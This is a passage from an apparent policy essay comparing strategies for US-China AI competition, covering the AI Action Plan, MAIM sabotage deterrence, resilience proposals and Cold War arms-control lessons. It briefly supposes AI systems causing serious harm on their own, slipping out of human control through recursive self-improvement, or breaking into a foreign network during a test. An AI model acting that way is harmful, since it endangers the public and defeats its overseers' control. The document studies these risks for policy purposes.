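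They add that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too, because the rival concludes that it has no alternative. This part of their argument bears most directly on the competitiveness measures. Building a fab to insure against a blockade is not racing by their definition, but it could still make a rival less confident that America will hold back. They do not count MAIM as racing, because it would slow both sides down, and they are undecided about whether deterrence is wise.

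In the Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race, because it has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race "manufactures" a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's investment as aggression and takes it as a reason to invest more.

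Arbel and Tokson's evidence that knowledge leaks is strong for AI models but weaker for chips. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Such leads depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that rivals cannot easily copy. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to compete in manufacturing, but it also gives rivals more reason to fear a lead there. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that AI systems that improve themselves would give one country a lasting lead. If self-improvement did accelerate sharply enough to do so, their case against racing would be much weaker, but attempting it would also be more dangerous.

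Fearon questions whether even superintelligence would let one state dominate another that has nuclear weapons. The stronger state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Thousands of steps would have to work together without a realistic test. The rival could add decoys, move its launchers unpredictably or smuggle bombs into its opponent's territory. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

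If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would be damaging but survivable for a nuclear power, and governments would have less reason to match each other's build-up. But he expects states to expand or change their nuclear forces if AI seems to threaten them. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence.

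His argument weakens the case for MAIM as well as for racing, since states have less reason to sabotage a project that cannot produce a strategic monopoly. But leaders may still believe that such a monopoly is possible. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI. They could start a war over a first strike that would never have worked, much as European leaders in 1914 acted on the mistaken belief that attacking gave them an advantage.

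### How China sees the competition

Whether American measures feed the race depends heavily on how Beijing interprets them, and much of the evidence on that comes from outsiders. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese perceptions agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and consider the application and spread of AI as important as the power of the best models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 finding by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments supported the view that it was racing to AGI. They also cite a February 2025 article in which Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued that China and the United States could keep AI under control if they worked together.

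Beijing's position may have changed since then. Its agreements with Washington in autumn 2026 suggest that Chinese leaders consider superintelligence worth discussing and that American pressure over chips has not stopped them from negotiating.

None of this shows that the American build-up has pushed China towards superintelligence. The security dilemma may be stronger in chipmaking, where China is investing heavily, but export controls and its own industrial ambitions could explain that investment even if China does not fear American fabs. The critics describe a plausible danger, but the evidence that it has already materialised is weak.

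### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the measures can answer that restraint may also invite attack. Jervis writes that Britain and France adopted a relaxed military posture between the world wars because they expected defence to have the advantage over attack and worried that a strong reaction to German rearmament would create unnecessary conflict. This would have left everyone secure if Germany had been content with its position, but Germany was not, and it looked for ways to break through a defensive stalemate. Jervis also asks whether a nuclear power that fails to answer its rival's build-up might look weak and "invite predation".

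This is a good argument against letting a country become helpless, but a weaker one for seeking an advantage. Even Mazarr, who wants to replace threats of sabotage with restraint and resilience, recommends investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much strength is enough, and a programme that measures success by relative power does not define that amount.

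A state can also show that its intentions are peaceful. In the naval agreements of the early 1920s, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made Japan more secure near home without enabling it to defeat the American navy farther away. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, although he thinks they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A promise about how a country will use its chips would also be much harder to check than the naval agreements, which covered warships and fortifications that are hard to hide.

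Finally, defenders can say that most of these dangers, such as rushed safety work and loss of control, come from a race to superintelligence, which the competitiveness measures do not require. A drone factory does not create these dangers, and a law on AI agents might reduce them. This defense is less convincing for chips, because a larger domestic supply would make such a race easier to start.

Analysts disagree about whether a faster race would be worse. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, with consequences that grow as AI becomes more capable. If Kreps is right, MAIM, rather than the competitiveness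 measures, needs defending on this point, because a standoff that postponed superintelligence could prolong the uncertainty she considers most dangerous.

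## The case for winning the race, as set out in America's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration treats AI as a race that the United States should win. Its main policy document is *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed as the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. Their stated goal is "global dominance" in AI. Trump, quoted at the front, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance.

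The plan has three pillars. The first is innovation, under which the government would cut regulation, fund research and speed up the use of AI in companies, federal agencies and the armed forces. The second is infrastructure, under which it would approve datacentres, chip factories and power plants faster. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid rapidly, and the administration sees this as an obstacle to dominance. The third is international diplomacy and security, which covers sales of American AI to allies and controls on what adversaries can buy.

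### What a lead is for

The administration expects a lead in AI to protect the country. The White House wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" so that they remain the strongest in the world. Being ahead also gives early warning. If government testers find that an American model can help someone build a biological weapon, they can prepare before adversaries have a similar model, which will probably be soon.

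The administration also expects a lead to let America set the world's standards, because it thinks whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" (the chips, models and applications that people use together) will set them. A country that trains its engineers on American systems will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones later. The administration therefore wants to sell its allies everything from hardware to software, and warns that they will otherwise turn to America's rivals.

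America and its close allies have near-monopolies on many of the components and processes used in chipmaking, which gives them bargaining power over countries that need this technology. The administration wants allies to copy its export controls. If allies sell China what America withholds, the administration would pressure them with tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which America claims authority over foreign goods made with its technology.

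The plan's introduction compares the contest to the space race. The comparison is poor because the moon landing settled the space race, whereas a country with the largest AI ecosystem can lose that position if its customers change suppliers.

Supporters of the plan could also answer MAIM with an argument from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because neither side could tell whether the other was cheating. A limit on superintelligence has the same weakness until inspectors can verify it, since a country that respects the limit could lose to one that does not. Supporters could therefore argue that, because deterrence might fail, it is safer to be ahead.

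### The two programmes compared

Much of the plan overlaps with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which appeared four months earlier.

| Measure | What both want | What only one wants | Purpose in the Action Plan | Purpose in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | More chip factories at home | Plan: fewer policy conditions on subsidies. Strategy: a focus on advanced AI chips | Jobs, technological leadership and protection from foreign disruption | Insurance against losing Taiwan's supply |
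| Military adoption | Faster use of AI in the armed forces | Plan: priority access to private computing in an emergency. Strategy: human approval for escalatory attacks | Military preeminence | Keeping pace with rivals without starting a war by accident |
| Rules for AI systems and agents | Government tests of frontier models for weapons risks | Plan: less regulation. Strategy: mandatory tests and legal duties for agents | Faster innovation | Trust and the prevention of harm |
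| Drones and robotics | A stronger domestic supply chain | Plan: federal investment in new manufacturing methods. Strategy: hotlines and exchanges with rivals | Industrial revival and defence | A supply that China cannot cut off |
| Foreign talent | More AI expertise at home | Plan: training for American workers. Strategy: easier visas for foreign AI scientists | Staff for the AI build-out | Staying at the forefront of research |
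| Export controls | Stricter enforcement, helped by chips that can report their location | Plan: new controls on chipmaking parts, and pressure on allies. Strategy: persuading China to guard its own chips | Denying computing power to adversaries | Mainly keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states |
| Datacentre security | Protection against hackers and disloyal insiders | Plan: military and intelligence sites that can withstand the most capable states. Strategy: remote sites open to inspection | Protecting sensitive government data | Keeping models from terrorists while rivals can still check for a bid for superintelligence |

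Both programmes would use location-reporting chips, but for partly different ends. The administration wants to know where the chips are so that it can keep them from China. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to stop smuggling into China and preserve the West's advantage in chips, but they hope China will act as a partner by keeping track of its own AI chips, because unaccounted-for chips would endanger both countries. The United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed because loose uranium posed a similar shared danger.

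They disagree more sharply about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House encourages American companies to release them because these models could become global standards. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on releasing any model with the skills of an expert virologist, since a release can't be undone. Open release also makes a lead harder to keep, because a Chinese company can download an American model as easily as an ally can.

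### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not mention superintelligence or AI systems that design their successors. It sets no limit on how capable American systems may become and gives rivals no way to inspect American projects. It does instruct federal agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. Because espionage is the lowest rung of MAIM's escalation ladder, this instruction prepares the United States to watch for a Chinese attempt to build superintelligence, but nothing in the plan helps China confirm that the United States is not attempting the same.

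These omissions do not commit the United States to building superintelligence. The plan leaves development to private companies and proposes no Manhattan Project. It also calls for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable ones.

The White House says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and it wants to fund research into entirely new ways of making AI more capable. Its plan includes no point at which the United States intends to stop, so Beijing has to guess how far American ambitions go.

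### American policy since the plan

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out. They promote exports of American AI, speed up permits for datacentres and bar what the administration calls "woke AI" from the federal government, according to the government's web page *AI Action Plan*. In December 2025 he signed another order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome.

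In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy uses federal data and supercomputers to build AI models and agents for scientific research. It covers fields such as energy and materials, and building superintelligence is not its stated purpose. But Trump's order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues think would most alarm Beijing.

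The 2025 National Security Strategy repeats the plan's argument about standards, calling for American technology and standards to lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It also names military superiority as the preferred way to deter a war over Taiwan.

The administration has been less consistent about chips. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, but that summer it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The plan makes this argument for sales to allies, but recommends denying advanced chips to adversaries.

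Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the restrictions Washington imposed just before the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen could test the détente between the United States and China. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators predicted further restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

Diplomacy has gone further than the plan suggested. In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Along with the superintelligence dialogue in September, they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).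 Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The administration still aims to win. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. Around the time of the September summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kratsios warned in a post that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according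 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, for instance if an American AI system broke into a Chinese network during a test. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments are talking about superintelligence, but none of the measures announced so far limits what either country may build or lets inspectors into its datacentres.

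### The same measures without a limit

Suppose the United States builds a chip factory and arranges for its armed forces to have priority access to private datacentres in an emergency. Under *Superintelligence Strategy*, it would also renounce a bid for superintelligence and let rivals check that it was keeping its word. Beijing could then see the factory as insurance against a blockade and the emergency access as ordinary war planning.

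The Action Plan includes both measures but does not renounce building superintelligence. The measures would be just as useful to a government that had decided to build it, because the factory would supply the chips and the emergency arrangements would help the government take control of computing capacity. Beijing could not rule out this purpose, even if nobody in Washington intended it.

Datacentre security raises a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying large datacentres because even a rumour of it could alarm a rival. The plan's strictest security standards apply only to military and intelligence sites, which any government would want to protect. Those standards would alarm a rival more if companies adopted them for the datacentres where they develop their most advanced models.

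Other parts of the plan should reassure rivals. It encourages open-weight models and calls for helping allies buy advanced chips, which a government that wanted a strategic monopoly would have little reason to do. These policies suggest that "dominance" mostly means a large share of the world market, which China could dislike without fearing for its survival. But rivals would most need to know what the administration would do if an American company came close to superintelligence, and the plan gives no indication of this.

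A limit also affects how much strength is enough. A state that wants only security can stop building once it can withstand a blockade or an attack. For a state that wants unchallenged dominance, a larger lead is always better, so its rivals have no reason to expect its build-up to level off.

### How large the American lead is

The case for winning depends on America's ability to stay ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private, and the strongest come from American companies. Epoch AI compares this gap in capability to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

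Researchers can estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's benchmark score and finding the first closed model that scored as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to 324 open models and finds that the best of them, GLM-5.2 from China, is 3.4 months behind. The lag was almost ten months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and it has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. This happened while the United States was restricting chip sales to China, which suggests that the restrictions did not stop Chinese developers from catching up, though they might have done so faster without the restrictions.

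Public benchmarks may make the followers look better than they are, because developers can train their models on the published questions. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are secret. If private tests are the better guide, the real lead could be about twice as long as public scores suggest.

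These figures measure the gap between open and closed models, which is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. The American lead is smaller than it looks if Chinese companies are withholding the weights of stronger models, and larger if American companies have stronger models they have not released.

A lead of a few months is not much use for early warning. Software companies would have time to fix some of the weaknesses that a new model could exploit, but the operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. Such a lead also would not guarantee that America sets the standards. Hugging Face users already download more Chinese models than American ones, although the best American models are ahead.

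The argument about bargaining power is stronger, because it rests mostly on chips and the machines that make them, which are much harder to copy than models. The White House expects adversaries to have the capabilities of today's American models "in the near future". That expectation is a good reason to test the models early, but it also implies that the United States would have to keep winning the race.

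### Whether the lead could grow

Supporters of the plan can reply that the lead may not stay this small. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to make a model and its benchmark performance. A country with more chips can therefore expect better models, and can also run more copies of them.

Customers may add to the advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training those models directly on user feedback. These companies also earn more, which lets them invest more. Chinese companies could do the same if they attracted enough paying customers, so this advantage depends on American companies keeping their market.

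Automated research could make a much bigger difference. Suppose an American project automates its research and begins to advance ten times as fast, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, and a Chinese project three months behind does the same three months later. In those three months, the American project makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 30. If both projects then advance at the same speed, the Chinese project stays three months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as before.

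If a shortage of chips limits the Chinese project to a fivefold speed-up, the American lead keeps growing. A year after the American project automated its research, that lead would equal 75 months of progress at the pace before automation. This calculation favours the leader because it assumes that progress does not get harder and that China cannot steal or copy American discoveries.

A lead that grew this way could last, but it would come from an intelligence recursion, the main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter. The United States would run the greatest risk of losing control of its AI, and China would have the strongest reason to attack American datacentres before the gap became too large to close. A lead based on chips would grow more slowly and be less dangerous to pursue. However, it requires the United States to keep the best chips from China for years, and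 since 2025 the US government has changed its policy several times on which chips China may buy.

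## The case for resilience instead of threats of sabotage

A country that cannot count on staying ahead in AI can prepare to survive a rival's advance. Several researchers at RAND prefer this to both a race for dominance and MAIM's threat to sabotage rivals' AI projects. They want states to be able to withstand attacks, accidents and economic upheaval caused by AI.

Their position grew out of a critique of MAIM that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The threat of a strike might also encourage a state to hurry, because it could block the strike if it reached superintelligence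 first. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and might attack because it misread what it saw.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. He expects gradual progress, with benefits delayed while scientists validate discoveries and factories make new products. He therefore worries less about one state suddenly dominating the rest than about separate dangers. Someone might use AI to invent a pathogen, hackers might use it to attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause serious harm on its own. Few of these dangers would come from another great power, so destroying a rival's datacentres would do little to prevent them.

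The strategy has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They could also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists making biological weapons with AI. The United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, including which capabilities were advancing fastest. It would also watch for misuse and loss of control, and try to identify who was behind any attack. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence on foreign armed forces.
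- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep developing and applying AI so that it did not fall decisively behind and take desperate action out of fear.
- **Society-wide resilience.** The United States would protect its AI industry by hiding and dispersing parts of it, defending it against hackers and physical attack, and building spare capacity. It would also strengthen cybersecurity, train the population and prepare essential services to keep running when their normal systems fail.

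Resilience is the central element. Investment is the element closest to the competitiveness measures, but it aims for rough parity with rivals instead of an advantage over them.

Mazarr recommends both concealment and transparency, which conflict, without explaining how to balance them. If China also hid its datacentres, American intelligence would know less about them, and Chinese promises of restraint would be harder to believe. Guards and spare capacity conflict less with transparency, because a rival can still see a well-defended datacentre.

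### Preparing for any outcome

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as it can. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down.

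Like Mazarr, they would make the AI industry more resilient. They would also develop countermeasures to the military capabilities that AI gives America's adversaries. If a rival were developing a new kind of drone swarm, for example, the United States would try to have a defence ready before the rival could use the swarm.

Countermeasures could work well if AI speeds up research in both countries by similar amounts, but they would be much less reliable if one country's research suddenly became ten times as fast.

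An anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes two agencies that Frelinger and Mueller propose, one to respond to AI threats and one to gather intelligence on them. The reviewer thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves, because they doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but rely on intelligence to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. The objection is only partly convincing, because a new weapon usually needs testing and production, which are easier to observe than progress inside a datacentre.

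### Resilience as a competitive advantage

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience can help a country win the five races that Kahl and Mitre describe. These include dominating the global AI ecosystem and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.

Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way failures might combine. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to already complex systems. In a Deloitte survey of firms that use AI, almost a quarter said they used agents at least moderately, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

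A country should therefore aim for the largest net benefit, which is the benefits of AI minus the cost of the damage. Jackson imagines a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but has 5 per cent lower costs from accidents and disruption. The table applies his idea to invented numbers. Both countries gain 100 a year in benefits, and the runner-up starts three years later.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time the runner-up needs to catch up |
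|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 240 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | None, because the winner has already lost 6 |

A small advantage in resilience matters a great deal when the damage from accidents nearly equals the value of AI, but hardly at all when the damage is small. Jackson likewise considers resilience less critical in his more favourable scenarios. His argument also assumes that the winner cannot stop others from competing. A state with a strategic monopoly could stop them, and lower costs would then not help the runner-up.

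Many of Jackson's recommendations are quite ordinary. Companies would limit how fast agents can act and which systems they can reach, so that an agent could not order thousands of parts by mistake. Power and water companies would keep the ability to operate manually, even if this were less efficient. Datacentre operators would develop ways to shut down one misbehaving AI system without cutting off their other customers.

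These precautions also protect other people, since one company's failure can spread through its customers. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. But a careful company can still suffer from a careless one's mistakes, so it has less reason to pay for precautions. Jackson suggests that companies cooperate or that governments take the lead. He notes that neither America's AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage.

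### The conflict over hardening

MAIM and resilience lead to opposite advice about frontier AI projects. MAIM works only if these projects stay vulnerable, because a state cannot deter a project it has no way to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against hardening them, while Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and defend them. If both superpowers followed Mazarr's advice successfully, neither could carry out the threat that MAIM depends on.

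Most of Jackson's measures do not create this conflict. A hospital that can work without AI does not stop a rival from sabotaging a training run, so a state could accept MAIM and still prepare its hospitals, banks and businesses for AI accidents. Electricity is a more difficult case because MAIM's escalation ladder includes attacks on power plants, and a more secure grid would protect AI projects as well as homes.

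Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. In his account, peace lasted because each side could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first futile, whereas MAIM relies on striking first to keep order. He wants states to keep many means of retaliation so that nobody expects to attack without being punished.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on preemption and was never supposed to work through retaliation. They give the same answer to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, which questions whether states could retaliate reliably or identify their attackers. They add that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

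This is a fair answer to the analogy, but it does not resolve Mazarr's practical concern. When states threaten to strike first, uncertainty gives them a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this danger. Dropping the threat might not remove the danger, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a promise of restraint would reassure a rival only if those preparations also stopped, which would be very hard to check.

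Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that protecting a developer's buildings, networks, staff and chip supply from a superpower would take so much time and effort in the near term that it would badly hurt competitiveness. Jackson's argument does not refute this reply, because limiting what agents can do is a far smaller task than keeping out a superpower's spies and missiles.

Hardening could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its project while refusing transparency and negotiations, rivals would have ample proof of its hostile intentions. Moving and protecting datacentres could take years, and a rival might sabotage them before the work was finished for fear of losing the chance. Before then, the rival would have to come to trust the promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes.

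The two sides also disagree about how easy sabotage would be, partly because they have different tasks in mind. Mazarr says that disabling a country's whole AI industry could mean hitting hundreds of targets. Stopping one intelligence recursion might take only an attack on a few large datacentres, or a hack that corrupts a single training run. Dispersing the computing across more sites would make stopping a recursion more like disabling the whole industry.

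Resilience is the better strategy if AI advances gradually, but the case for keeping projects vulnerable to sabotage is stronger if recursive AI development could produce a decisive lead within months. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might behave differently if they faced strategic defeat at a single threshold.

### What the competitiveness measures protect

Hendrycks and colleagues did not propose the competitiveness measures as a defence against sabotage, but some would serve as one.

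| Measure | What it could protect | What stays exposed or becomes more so |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chipmaking | The supply of chips, including replacements for destroyed ones | Existing datacentres and the new fabs |
| Drones | The supply of drones, and datacentres if the drones can intercept attackers | Networks and staff |
| AI in command and control | The armed forces' ability to detect an attack and respond quickly | Military software, which becomes a new target |
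| AI in cyber offence | The country's own networks, if it repairs the flaws it finds | The same networks, if it keeps the flaws secret for use in attacks |
| Law for AI agents | Companies and customers harmed by careless agents | AI projects that a superpower targets |
| Immigration of AI scientists | The expertise needed to rebuild after an attack | Open laboratories that a foreign agent could join |
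| Political stability | The government's ability to cope with disruption | Datacentres and chip supplies |

Domestic chipmaking increases a country's resilience the most, because rivals are less able to stop its AI projects by cutting off their chips. Cyber skills could protect networks just as much, but only if the government gives up some of its means of attack to fix its own weaknesses. Laws on AI agents, immigration and political stability leave AI projects about as vulnerable as before, so they are easier to combine with MAIM.

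Political stability is also a large part of resilience. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants faced severe economic disruption caused by AI. The games explored what preparations a country would need for a period when its economy, its social legitimacy and its control over technology might all collapse. These preparations would not make a rival's AI project harder or easier to sabotage.

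Rapid AI adoption can leave a country more exposed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through America's critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Jackson points out that many companies may run their AI tools in a single datacentre. A rival that attacked such a datacentre to stop a recursion could also interrupt hospitals, banks and factories. The victim would be more likely to treat the sabotage as an attack on the whole country, which makes the threat more dangerous to carry out.

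A state could try to avoid this by protecting the datacentres that serve its economy and leaving those that develop frontier models exposed. It could then grow stronger without shielding the projects its rivals fear most. But rivals would need to inspect the protected datacentres too, since their chips could also run a recursion.

The government would also have to tell AI companies that it was deliberately leaving some of their most valuable property open to foreign attack. It might manage this while AI is a modest part of the economy and attacks seem unlikely. If AI produced a large share of GDP, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, investors and voters would have much more to lose and would probably demand protection.

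## What the Cold War shows about competing under deterrence

The four positions differ on whether states can compete safely while deterring one another from the most dangerous step. The United States and the Soviet Union competed under such deterrence from the late 1960s. Each could still destroy the other after suffering a surprise nuclear attack, an ability known as a secure second strike, so neither could expect to win a nuclear war. Yet they kept competing in weapons, technology and prestige. Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare their approach to containment, hope AI rivals can also compete this way below the level of superintelligence.

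### Snyder's paradox

A deadlock at the nuclear level can make smaller conflicts more likely. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox, and the political scientist Glenn Snyder described it in his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He reasoned that when two states know they cannot disarm each other, they "will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war" and might even use a few nuclear weapons (quoted in *Just Like Yesterday*, a 2023 review of four books on nuclear competition). The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had already written in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited war more likely, as Krepon notes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*.

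A small war is worth fighting only if the value of the prize, minus the ordinary losses from fighting, exceeds the chance of nuclear escalation multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the net prize is worth 10 and the damage from a nuclear war is 100,000. The small war then makes sense only if leaders put the chance of escalation below 1 in 10,000. A nuclear stalemate lowers that chance, because neither government would start a nuclear war on purpose. Robert Jervis replied that a small war is still dangerous because it can escalate even if nobody wants it to.

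The superpowers never fought each other directly, but they armed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, where millions of people died. Krepon writes that deterrence channelled their rivalry into "safer" pursuits, but these were safer mainly for Americans and Russians.

India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. An Indian review committee concluded that the tests had possibly left room for a major conventional war up to a certain threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited this room. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* accepts that the stability-instability paradox encouraged violence between the superpowers but denies that it explains conflict in South Asia. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) considers a limited conventional war between the United States and China in East Asian waters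 more likely than a land war in Europe was during the Cold War.

### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972 the superpowers signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One of them was a five-year freeze on the number of intercontinental missile silos and submarine launch tubes. The freeze mattered most for the Soviet Union. According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles had grown from about 1,000 to about 1,500 during the talks, while the American missile force had stayed the same size since 1967.

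The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains. Both sides could therefore fit their missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target. By the late 1970s the United States had the same number of missiles as in 1967, but they could hit more than four times as many targets.

| American missile | Number of missiles | Targets each could hit | Total targets |
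|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Minuteman II and Titan II (land) | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All missiles | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

In 1972 the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500, including bombs and missiles on aircraft. In 1990 they declared 10,563 and 10,271, respectively, under the counting rules of START, a later treaty that reduced these forces.

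American negotiators had a reason to leave MIRVs out. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* says the United States had successfully tested them five years before the Soviet Union. Krepon (2016) quotes a later judgement that refusing a ban harmed American security, and that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had thought a ban would be a weak opening move for a new administration.

The American advantage did not last. American confidence turned to worry in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its larger land-based missiles, Jasen Castillo writes in the *Book Review Roundtable* that Mahnken introduced on Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution that Failed*. The 308 heaviest Soviet missiles could carry up to ten warheads each, or about three for every Minuteman silo.

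MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, 100 single-warhead missiles can threaten 50 silos, while 100 missiles with ten warheads each can threaten 500. An essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, similarly argues that SALT I had reduced the danger of surprise attack by roughly balancing the two sides' launchers, but that multiple warheads gave the advantage back to the attacker.

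Limiting launchers moved the competition into something more dangerous that the agreement did not cover. An agreement that limited only the number of AI datacentres could similarly encourage states to put more computing power in each one.

### An agreement to stay vulnerable

The other SALT I agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Without such limits, each side would have added missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In the *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Nina Tannenwald says the treaty codified mutual vulnerability.

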